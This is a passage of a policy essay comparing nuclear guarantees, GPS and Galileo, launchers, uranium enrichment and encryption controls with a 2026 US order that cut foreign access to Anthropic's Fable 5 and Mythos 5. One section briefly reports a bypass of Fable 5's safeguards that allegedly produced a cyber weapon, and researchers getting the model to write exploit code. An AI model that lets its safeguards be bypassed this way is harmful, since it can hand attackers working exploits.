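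In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A state outside an AI project in which the United States held 52% of the votes might well raise the same objection.

Hatz's defence works less well when the nuclear comparison is used to make predictions. A failed treaty can offer lessons even if AI is very different from uranium. But the prediction that guarantees will restrain AI programmes because they restrained nuclear ones depends on states having similar reasons to build and to hold back in both cases. Several differences weaken that assumption.

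Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are fairly easy to separate. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that provide for peaceful nuclear energy without those steps. A protector can therefore give an ally most of the civilian benefits and ask it to give up only the dangerous part. AI can't be divided this way, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. A state that promised to forgo dangerous AI would also have to forgo much of the useful kind, and would want a far better guarantee in return.

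AI also makes money, whereas a nuclear arsenal earns its owner nothing. An ally that feels safe therefore has little reason beyond prestige to pay for an arsenal. The benefit *B* of having a domestic industry is close to zero for bombs, but for AI models it may be large enough that a state would build them even under a perfect guarantee. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so a government that promised not to build would have to restrain its own companies to keep that promise.

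States that consider building a bomb also face restraints that have no real equivalent in AI. They risk breaching the NPT, sanctions and perhaps a preventive attack. The European experts pointed to norms and national identity as well as the American alliance. No treaty forbids a country from training a large language model, and governments boast about doing it. These other restraints did much to reinforce nuclear guarantees, so a guarantee would probably achieve less for AI than the nuclear record suggests.

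AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear technology. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border takes time and attracts attention, while anyone can download published weights. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Hedging is therefore far cheaper with AI, because a ministry can store a usable model on its own machines, whereas West Germany and Japan had to build industrial plants to shorten their path to a bomb.

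AI also becomes more valuable gradually as its capabilities improve. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. A model a year behind the frontier is still useful to a state, but it would not provide anything like the security that France gained from its first bombs. Partial independence in AI is therefore worth having, but a state must keep paying for new models to maintain it. A nuclear arsenal remains dangerous for decades, whereas an AI model loses much of its value as newer ones appear.

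Lanoszka's point about starting and stopping applies differently to AI. A protector can't recall model weights that have spread, so part of an AI programme is even harder to reverse than a nuclear one. But a programme that aims for the frontier needs new chips and money every year, and a renewed guarantee could persuade a finance ministry to stop paying. The protector would therefore have more chances to win the state back than Washington had with France.

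Chips are the closest parallel to nuclear materials. Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and that few actors have the computing power to build advanced models. According to AI Frontiers, the parallel is weak because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China and other countries may learn to make them. But for now, the United States could restrict chip supplies to pressure an ally that wanted to train a frontier model. It would have less leverage over an ally content to run an older model on machines it already owned.

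Even with these caveats, the behaviour of allies is informative. They have tended to react more to visible withdrawals than to the wording of promises, and most of those that lost confidence argued, explored or hedged but never finished a weapon. On that pattern, the June order is closer to Nixon's troop cuts than to a hostile speech, because it was a visible withdrawal. Restoring access would not bring back all the trust, particularly if Washington could issue the same order again.

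The promises also differ in how often they are tested. A protector almost never has to carry out a nuclear guarantee, so an ally can go decades without learning whether it was sincere, while a customer of hosted AI tests its supply guarantee with every use. Years of good service should build trust faster than an untested promise to fight, but a single interruption is also much clearer evidence that the guarantee is unreliable.

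## Promises of supply: what satellite navigation, launchers, uranium fuel and encryption show

In the twentieth century, other countries had reason to doubt the American supply of four technologies: satellite navigation, space launchers, enriched uranium and strong encryption. Someone outside the United States eventually built an alternative to each. These cases are popular examples of distrust leading to independence, but they are a biased sample, because people remember Galileo, the European navigation system, and forget the many governments that kept using the American one.

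### Satellite navigation

The American military runs GPS, which lets a receiver work out its position by timing signals from several satellites. Civilians use it free of charge. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a position could be wrong by about 100 metres.

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999), a proposal to the EU's governments, set out the reasons for a European satellite navigation system. The Commission worried that Europe would not control navigation on which lives depended, and that Washington might later change GPS or charge heavily for it. It wanted European firms to have a fair share of a market that it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005, and it expected building the system to support 20,000 jobs. It also complained that GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north, and that regulators could not certify it for uses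 such as electronic toll collection.

Washington had refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the world standard, the United States would consider issuing a statement of intent to keep the signal free of direct charges, stop blurring it, and give notice before any planned withdrawal. This was a very weak guarantee of supply, because Washington had not committed even to issuing the statement.

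A stronger American guarantee would probably not have been enough either. The European Commission had set four conditions for a joint system: firm guarantees against disruption, full participation in design and operation, a full role in control, and a chance for European industry to compete in every part of the market. Woodward and Rogoyski explain Galileo by the weakness of American assurances, but even a perfect supply guarantee would have met only the first condition.

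In May 2000 President Bill Clinton ended the blurring of civilian GPS signals. This removed one of Europe's complaints, but the United States could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe continued its own programme despite the better service, and later that year the Commission still called its own satellites a "prerequisite for the EU's independence" in navigation, according to *Galileo project set to continue*, from the EU's research news service, CORDIS.

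The Commission had estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion, plus up to €205 million a year to run. Spread over 15 years, the higher estimate, including running costs, comes to about €400 million a year, or €27 million for each of the EU's 15 members at the time. Few of them would have paid for the whole system, but they could afford a share. The project then went far over budget. Private investors were supposed to pay part of the cost, but the partnership with them collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took over. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal, and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020.

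Independence did not make the service more reliable, at least at first. Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, but most users hardly noticed because their receivers also picked up GPS. The Commission had argued in 1999 that two independent but compatible systems could back each other up.

### Rival systems and wartime stories

Woodward and Rogoyski present the Russian and Chinese systems as responses to the same danger, but this is only partly true. The Soviet Union began launching GLONASS satellites in 1982 as a military counterpart to GPS, before civilians depended much on the American system. Russia let GLONASS decay in the 1990s and restored worldwide coverage in 2011. A state that regards the owner of a service as a military rival has reason to build its own even if the owner has never broken a promise.

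China approved the first version of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 1994. According to a popular story, which a retired Chinese officer told years later, Chinese forces lost track of some of the missiles they fired into the sea near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS. The interference, if it happened, came too late to have started BeiDou, but it may have made the military more willing to pay for a worldwide system, which China completed in 2020.

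Indians tell a similar story, that Washington refused their country's request for GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. The story seems to rest on later recollections, and it is unclear what Washington would have refused. Anyone with a receiver could pick up the degraded civilian signal, so any request was presumably for the precise military one. India later built its own navigation system, but only a regional one.

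Neither story can explain Galileo. The Commission published its proposal in February 1999, three months before the Kargil war began, and said it was worried about control, charges and industry. European governments clearly cared about the possibility of denial, but no dramatic denial prompted them to act.

Most countries never built a satellite navigation system, and only the United States, Russia, China and the EU have worldwide ones. In 1998 Japan joined the United States in recognising GPS as the global standard, and it later launched a few satellites that improve GPS over its own territory. Even Europe began by supplementing existing systems. CORDIS's *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development* describes a plan to add a European component to the American and Russian signals first and to develop a separate system in parallel.

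When Britain left the EU, it lost its role in Galileo's encrypted government service. It studied building a national satellite navigation system, at an estimated cost of £3 to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. Britain had helped pay for an independent system when many partners shared the bill, but it declined to fund one alone.

### Launchers

In the 1960s the United States launched European scientific satellites free or at low cost. But communications satellites could make money, and from 1965 American policy was to refuse help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellite systems outside Intelsat, the global network in which the American member initially held a 61% share.

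In 1968 the directors of Symphonie, a Franco-German project for two communications satellites, asked NASA to launch them. NASA agreed, for a fee, provided that both sides understood the satellites to be experimental. The directors concluded that the United States would not launch a working commercial system, and they favoured a European rocket even though it looked riskier and more expensive.

Washington then spent several years looking for a promise that Europe would accept. In 1969 it invited Europe to join its next space programme, including the Space Shuttle. The expected European contribution was about $1 billion, roughly the cost of a European launcher. William Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the Europeans would give up their own launcher only if the United States assured them it would launch their regional communications satellites.

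The United States changed its assurance during the talks. In October 1970 an American official wrote that the United States would launch a European system unless Intelsat's members found against it, which the Europeans took to require a two-thirds vote. Four months later the United States sent a second letter, requiring two-thirds of the members to vote in favour. Europe had thought it needed 26 of the 77 members to support it or stay neutral, but it now needed 52 votes in favour. The American satellite industry had lobbied for the change. European negotiators could reasonably conclude that a later letter could change any assurance they received.

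By October 1972 the promise looked much better. The White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) offered launches to all countries on a "non-discriminatory, reimbursable basis" for peaceful projects consistent with international agreements. But Intelsat's rules still applied to communications satellites. In July 1973 ministers from ten European countries approved Ariane anyway, and it first flew in December 1979.

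ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's maker, attributes the programme to the American refusal to launch the Symphonie satellites without a "draconian non-compete clause". Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also says that Washington forbade any commercial use of the satellites. The condition was real, but it only partly explains Ariane. European governments had been developing a launcher, Europa, together since the early 1960s, and had to replace it after it failed in 1971. France also wanted rockets for its nuclear force. The final agreement to launch Symphonie on American rockets came in June 1974, almost a year after ministers had approved Ariane.

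European governments were willing to pay more for their own launchers in case the United States refused them a launch. In 1971 Europe's space research organisation agreed to prefer European launchers as long as they cost no more than 125% of comparable foreign ones. That ceiling would no longer apply if the United States refused a launch.

Ariane also earned money directly, unlike Galileo's free basic signal. European governments had too few satellites to keep the rocket in regular production, so the programme had to sell launches worldwide, according to a first-hand account in Via Satellite (2026). Its first outside order came in 1977 from Intelsat, whose rules had helped push Europe to build the rocket. By the early 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

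Britain had argued since 1966 that European launchers would be outdated and uncompetitive beside American ones. It cancelled its own small rocket in 1971 and planned to use American launchers instead. British and French ministers had heard the same American promises, but Britain cared more than France about price and less about having its own launcher.

### Enriched uranium

Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are of the type that splits easily, and enrichment raises that share to around 3%. For years the US government was the only supplier of enrichment outside the communist countries. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law review article, argues that American policy hastened the loss of that monopoly.

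In September 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before they needed their first fuel. Customers rushed to sign, and in July 1974 the commission stopped taking orders because its three plants were full. It had signed these contracts for reactors totaling 166,000 megawatts, a quarter of it abroad. Requests for another 91,000 megawatts were waiting, more than four-fifths of it foreign. A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, so foreign customers were left without contracts to fuel the equivalent of some 75 large reactors.

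The United States offered some uranium fuel customers conditional contracts, and President Richard Nixon promised that it would fulfil these in any event. It signed 27. Customers later converted two into firm contracts and cancelled the other 25, in some cases because they had taken over another buyer's firm American contract.

Customers with political ties to the US government did better than others. *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*, a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that in June 1974 the commission signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour presidential commitments. It was keeping American utilities waiting at the time. A presidential promise could evidently move a customer up the queue, but this would probably have done little to reassure customers without one.

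Late in 1974 the NSSM 209 Study Group's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* found that foreign customers had presidential assurances but would clearly have preferred contracts. The delay was giving them more reason to buy elsewhere or start their own enrichment programmes. American officials also worried about losing influence, because customers who depended on American fuel had to accept American safeguards against weapons use.

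The American suspension strengthened a European effort that was at least four years old. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and France led the creation of another, Eurodif, in 1972. European reactor makers disliked depending on the United States, whose reactor makers competed with them. West Germany and others had also begun to order enrichment from the Soviet Union. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the European Community's governments had passed a resolution on building enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974).

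These plants were expensive. Papers in the Ford Library put the cost of one large American plant, expected to be fully operational in 1983, at $2.75 billion in 1974 dollars. Eurodif's plant in southern France began production in 1979. The investment paid off, and Urenco now owns the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

Sharing a plant did not protect every partner, because access to a shared capability still depends on whoever controls the site. Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif in 1975 but never received any enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited this experience to justify enriching uranium at home.

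### Whether fuel banks changed anyone's mind

Enrichment plants can also make material for bombs, so governments have looked for ways to reassure countries that don't have them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. Donors paid $150 million for it, and the last deliveries arrived in 2019. A country that loses its supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's safeguards conditions. Russia keeps another reserve at Angarsk in Siberia.

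Neither reserve appears to have persuaded a country to give up enrichment. The best-known country to renounce it is the United Arab Emirates, which did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before the IAEA's board approved its fuel bank. The UAE received American nuclear cooperation in return and later signed fuel contracts with several suppliers. Iran, the country that most worried supporters of the reserves, continued to enrich uranium.

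The fuel banks may still have discouraged some countries from enriching uranium, since a country that never starts an enrichment programme leaves little evidence of why. They were also not a strict test of whether promises of supply prevent enrichment, because the IAEA does not ask users of its bank to renounce it. But a reserve of one reactor load offers little to a country with a large nuclear industry, and nothing to a government that wants enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb.

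Most countries with nuclear power do not enrich uranium, and most chose not to long before fuel banks existed. Finland and Switzerland have run reactors for decades on fuel enriched abroad. Relying on foreign enrichment is fairly safe for them because several suppliers now compete for their business. The European plants probably did more than any fuel bank to make enrichment unnecessary for other countries.

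### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. For decades the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, mainly to protect its ability to read foreign communications. American companies could usually sell only weak versions abroad.

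Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe a 1992 deal that made it easy to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer at the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key. American software companies made over half their sales abroad and disliked maintaining two versions, so many Americans got the weak version too.

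The US government also sought built-in access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed a stronger encryption system with a trap door for government use, and later it offered easier export terms to companies that promised to develop ways of recovering users' keys. These offers made foreign customers more suspicious. Reports of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, then convinced many Europeans that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States.

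Foreign companies filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about 18 months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and took half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales. Brokat collapsed in 2001.

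An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for this survey, and the number of products is a poor guide to how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. The Commerce Department argued that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. This was a fair point about ordinary users, who took whatever encryption came with their software, but a much weaker one about anyone determined to find something better.

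Free software made the export controls even harder to enforce. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called PGP with keys far longer than the rules allowed. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the US government did not challenge it. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

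Diffie and Landau judge that the controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Encryption was always easy to copy once someone had written it down, but until the 1970s governments kept most of the knowledge secret, and until the internet few private customers wanted it. The controls failed once the knowledge became public and a large market existed.

The later history complicates the claim that American export controls created the foreign encryption industry. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 546 foreign products, fewer than in 1999, and noted that very few of the earlier ones had survived. But foreign products made up 63% of all those counted, up from 41% in 1997. The surveys used different methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, foreign developers evidently did not need the controls to stay in business.

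### Why some users built and others did not

| | Cost of an alternative | Time from decision to use | Ease of copying | Commercial return | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | About €10 billion | Over 15 years | Hard | Weak for the operator | Yes, through the EU |
| Launchers | About $1 billion in early-1970s money | 6 years | Hard | Strong | Yes, ten countries |
| Uranium enrichment | Nearly $3 billion per plant in 1974 money | 7 years or more | Hard, and partly secret | Strong | Yes, in two groups |
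| Encryption | As little as one programmer's time | Months to a few years | Easy once published | Strong for some firms | Not needed |

Encryption was cheaper and easier to copy than the other three technologies. An alternative took little more than a programmer's time, so distrust alone was enough to produce one, and individuals and small companies could act without waiting for a government. The other three technologies needed billions, and European states pooled their money for each. None of these three programmes began with the event that people usually blame for it. Europe was working on launchers before NASA's reply about Symphonie and on enrichment before the American suspension, and Galileo went ahead after the blurring of GPS had stopped.

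A commercial return made Ariane and Urenco much easier to justify, but it is not essential. Private investors stayed away from Galileo largely because it is hard to profit from a navigation signal when the American one is free, and governments carried on at public expense. Of the four cases, Galileo is therefore the best evidence that the wish for control can sustain a programme without much revenue, although the Commission also hoped for jobs and receiver sales.

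The ability to share costs matters as much as distrust in explaining who built an alternative to GPS. Japan had similar reasons to worry about GPS but no comparable group of neighbours to share the cost, and it settled for a system that supplements GPS. Once a few groups had built alternatives, other countries had less reason to build their own, and a phone in Brazil, for example, can now use four navigation systems that Brazil did not pay for.

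### Where a hosted AI model fits

Hosted AI most resembles GPS. Both are continuous services that run on the provider's equipment, and a user who loses access keeps nothing. Customers in the other cases had more protection against losing access. A satellite stays in orbit after its launch, a power station can store fuel for years, and encryption software keeps working on the buyer's computer. A stored open-weight model gives an AI user similar protection.

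GPS differs from AI services in two ways. An AI developer can see who its customers are and refuse any one of them, but GPS is a broadcast, so its owner can do neither. An AI developer also loses sales when it cuts customers off, whereas a government that withholds GPS from civilians loses no subscription revenue.

Hosted AI, like launchers, can come with conditions on use. Symphonie's owners could have a launch as long as they did not compete commercially, and some AI providers similarly forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models. Such a condition does little harm to most users, but it restricts the ones who want to become independent. AI also offers the kind of worldwide market that made Ariane commercially viable. However, a latecomer to AI would face several strong competitors, while Ariane competed mainly with one country's rockets.

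Uranium enrichment is the closest parallel to a shortage of computing power. American plants ran out of capacity in 1974, and most of the customers in the queue were foreign. A developer with too few chips might also serve its own government and largest customers first, without intending to coerce the rest. New data centres, like enrichment plants, cost billions, so a customer cannot quickly replace the lost supply.

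Woodward and Rogoyski compare encryption with open-weight AI models, and the parallel is a good one because anyone can copy those models. The encryption case is often cited to show that controls on AI must fail, but the parallel doesn't hold for hosted models, because the developer never hands over the software. The 40-bit key is the useful parallel for hosted AI, since a government can allow foreigners a weaker version instead of cutting them off. Customers who find out may distrust even the full version when they finally get it.

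None of the earlier cases involved a product that improved as quickly as frontier AI. Galileo arrived almost 18 years after the Commission proposed it and was still worth having, because accurate positioning hardly becomes obsolete. An AI model that took even three years to build would have to compete with models several generations newer than the ones it was meant to replace.

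## What governments did when access to AI models was withdrawn in 2026

On 12 June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide, the kind of cut-off that European users of GPS had worried about for years but never experienced. Other governments then had to decide whether to ask for access to be restored, pay for alternatives, or wait.

### The tiers of 2025

The United States had planned a more orderly restriction in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule shortly before leaving office. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes the rule as a worldwide, three-tier licensing framework for advanced chips and certain AI models. It favoured 18 countries, treated about 25 as adversaries, and capped chip purchases by a middle tier that included NATO members such as Poland.

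The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted open-weight models. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters would have needed authorisation to send the covered weights to a broad set of countries, although companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception. The rule also applied to some weights that foreigners had trained on chips made with American technology, so a state that trained a frontier model at home on NVIDIA chips might have needed US permission to share it.

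The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. But governments could at least tell how the rule would affect them. It had published tiers, four months' notice and exceptions for allies, and it did not restrict ordinary hosted use of American models. The order of June 2026 had none of these features.

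### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, with no exception for allies.

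Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working. This limited the damage, since most customers could switch to an older Anthropic model.

On 26 June the department sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, was therefore restored first, to selected American organisations, while the public version remained unavailable.

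The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign cyber defenders had to wait longer. Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos to scan their systems for flaws, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5.

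Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and significant computing power. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

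A smaller change, to Anthropic's privacy policy, could matter more to foreign customers. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the policy now says Anthropic may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. In June, the US government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, who could be expected to complain. If Anthropic can now tell them apart, a second order could spare Americans and would meet less opposition at home. Foreign customers therefore have reason to think the risk of another cutoff is higher, even though access has returned.

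### Why the reason matters to foreign customers

The US government did not publish the letter or its evidence, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave its side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards produced a working cyber weapon. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

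Anthropic answered that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It later ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could also get from a Chinese model.

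Froman mentions two other explanations. Some people believed Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also notes this speculation and says it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

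Each explanation implies a different hedge for a state that depends on American models. If the US government was retaliating against one company, a second American supplier would have been enough protection. If it feared what the model could do, it would probably restrict any American model that became as capable, so the second supplier would have to be outside the United States. If it objected to the Korean deal, the problem was foreign access itself, and even a close ally could lose access.

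OpenAI's experience suggests that more than a private feud with Anthropic was behind the restrictions. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, yet the government had it limit the release of GPT-5.6 on the same day that Commerce partly relaxed the order on Anthropic. A ministry that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in mid-June would have kept access to GPT-5.5 but had to wait for GPT-5.6. Personal hostility may still have made the order against Anthropic harsher, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated that order.

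### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department often sends "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It has used them to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security, the June letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

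Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when an export might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' capabilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about such users, but knows of no earlier case in which the government used that worry to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country.

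The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. An American court might eventually agree, but that gives a foreign ministry little reassurance. The Commerce Department imposed the order in an evening and lifted it 18 days later, and few lawsuits are decided that quickly. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Even a customer that expected to win in court would have to go without the model for the weeks before the judgment.

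### The G7 asks for access

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that, around the opening dinner, several delegations raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that would exempt a limited number of countries or companies from the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron led the talks and also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise rather than a purely French idea or an American concession.

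Macron called the American move "strictly nationalist" but welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. The National (2026) quotes her as saying that it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could safely use the best models.

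Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, which Newsday (2026) compares to an insurance policy. France would hedge by trying to keep its American supplier while strengthening a domestic one. He gave no figure in the remarks Newsday reports.

The summit produced very little that customers could rely on. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Nine days later, the US Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners", all of them American organisations. In October, the US government still had not published a framework showing allies whether they qualified.

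Most allied leaders first responded to losing access by asking for it back, as the case for guarantees would predict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that had decided to build its own model would also have wanted American access while developing it.

### Europe's plans and Europe's money

The European Union's largest policy response came nine days before the Commerce letter. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), dated 3 June, presents two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in energy. Neither law can take effect until the member states and the European Parliament agree on it. They decide on the cloud and AI law on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud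 and AI Development Act* (2026).

The sums attached to the package include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and large computing centres. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly mobilisation targets, which include money the Commission hopes private investors will spend.

The plan for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running models, shows how long it can take to get from such a target to a budget. Von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, so the June order did not cause it. The Commission did not open the call for up to seven of the centres until 30 July 2026.

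| Gigafactory money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total investment the Commission hopes for | More than €30 billion |
| Private investment within that total | At least €20 billion |
| EU and national public funding | Up to €10 billion |
| EU share of the public funding | €5 billion |
| EU money available now | About €1 billion |

Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which draws on interviews with people in the industry, explains that the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed on. The public money would pay only for chips, so investors would have to pay for buildings, network connections, staff and electricity.

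By late October the Commission had received no bids for the AI gigafactories. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The Commission then delayed it again. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December as the new date for the part of the call that Spain plans to enter, while Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* gives 4 February 2027. Nobody had started building any of the gigafactories by the end of November.

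Companies may be waiting for clearer rules, but they also doubt that they would find customers. Fakti.bg's interviewees said that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The call requires an even split between training and running models, but the interviewees estimated that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running. This suggests that the June order did not persuade many European firms to train models themselves, although they may well have wanted more choice about whose models they ran.

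Even finished gigafactories would leave Europe dependent on the United States for hardware, because the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to help bidders get chips, and presented this as part of a trade deal with the United States.

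### India, Rio de Janeiro and the other middle powers

India lost access weeks after joining Project Glasswing. A senior official said the government would try to restore access through diplomacy and that companies would have to deal with any lost revenue themselves (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). One Indian cybersecurity executive expected banks to return to older tools and manual reviews, so that fixing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. The executive's company sells security services, but the example shows why an outage of a few weeks could do harm.

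The Indian government was also seeking a much larger budget for the second phase of the India AI Mission, its national programme, so that more start-ups could develop foundation models. It had begun seeking the increase before the order, and developers had already launched four models under the programme at a summit in Delhi in February. The order may have made the larger budget easier to defend.

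New models appeared within days of the 12 June order. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model a day later, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Z.ai could not have trained a large model overnight, and Rio had probably begun adapting Qwen well before the order, but the order gave them a better reason to advertise work that was nearly finished. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that none of this was a coincidence, which may be true of how the models were marketed.

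South Korea had a stronger domestic fallback than most countries. The consortium behind A.X K1 finished training it by December 2025, and its technical report already mentioned reducing "reliance on foreign proprietary models". Anyone may download the weights and use them commercially, so no foreign government can withdraw the current version. In the first half of 2026, the country also started work on a model for its shipbuilding industry.

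Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of publicly disclosed investment in the CNAS index, and Japan made most of its plans before June. The Japanese developer Sakana promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" after the order made that risk a practical concern.

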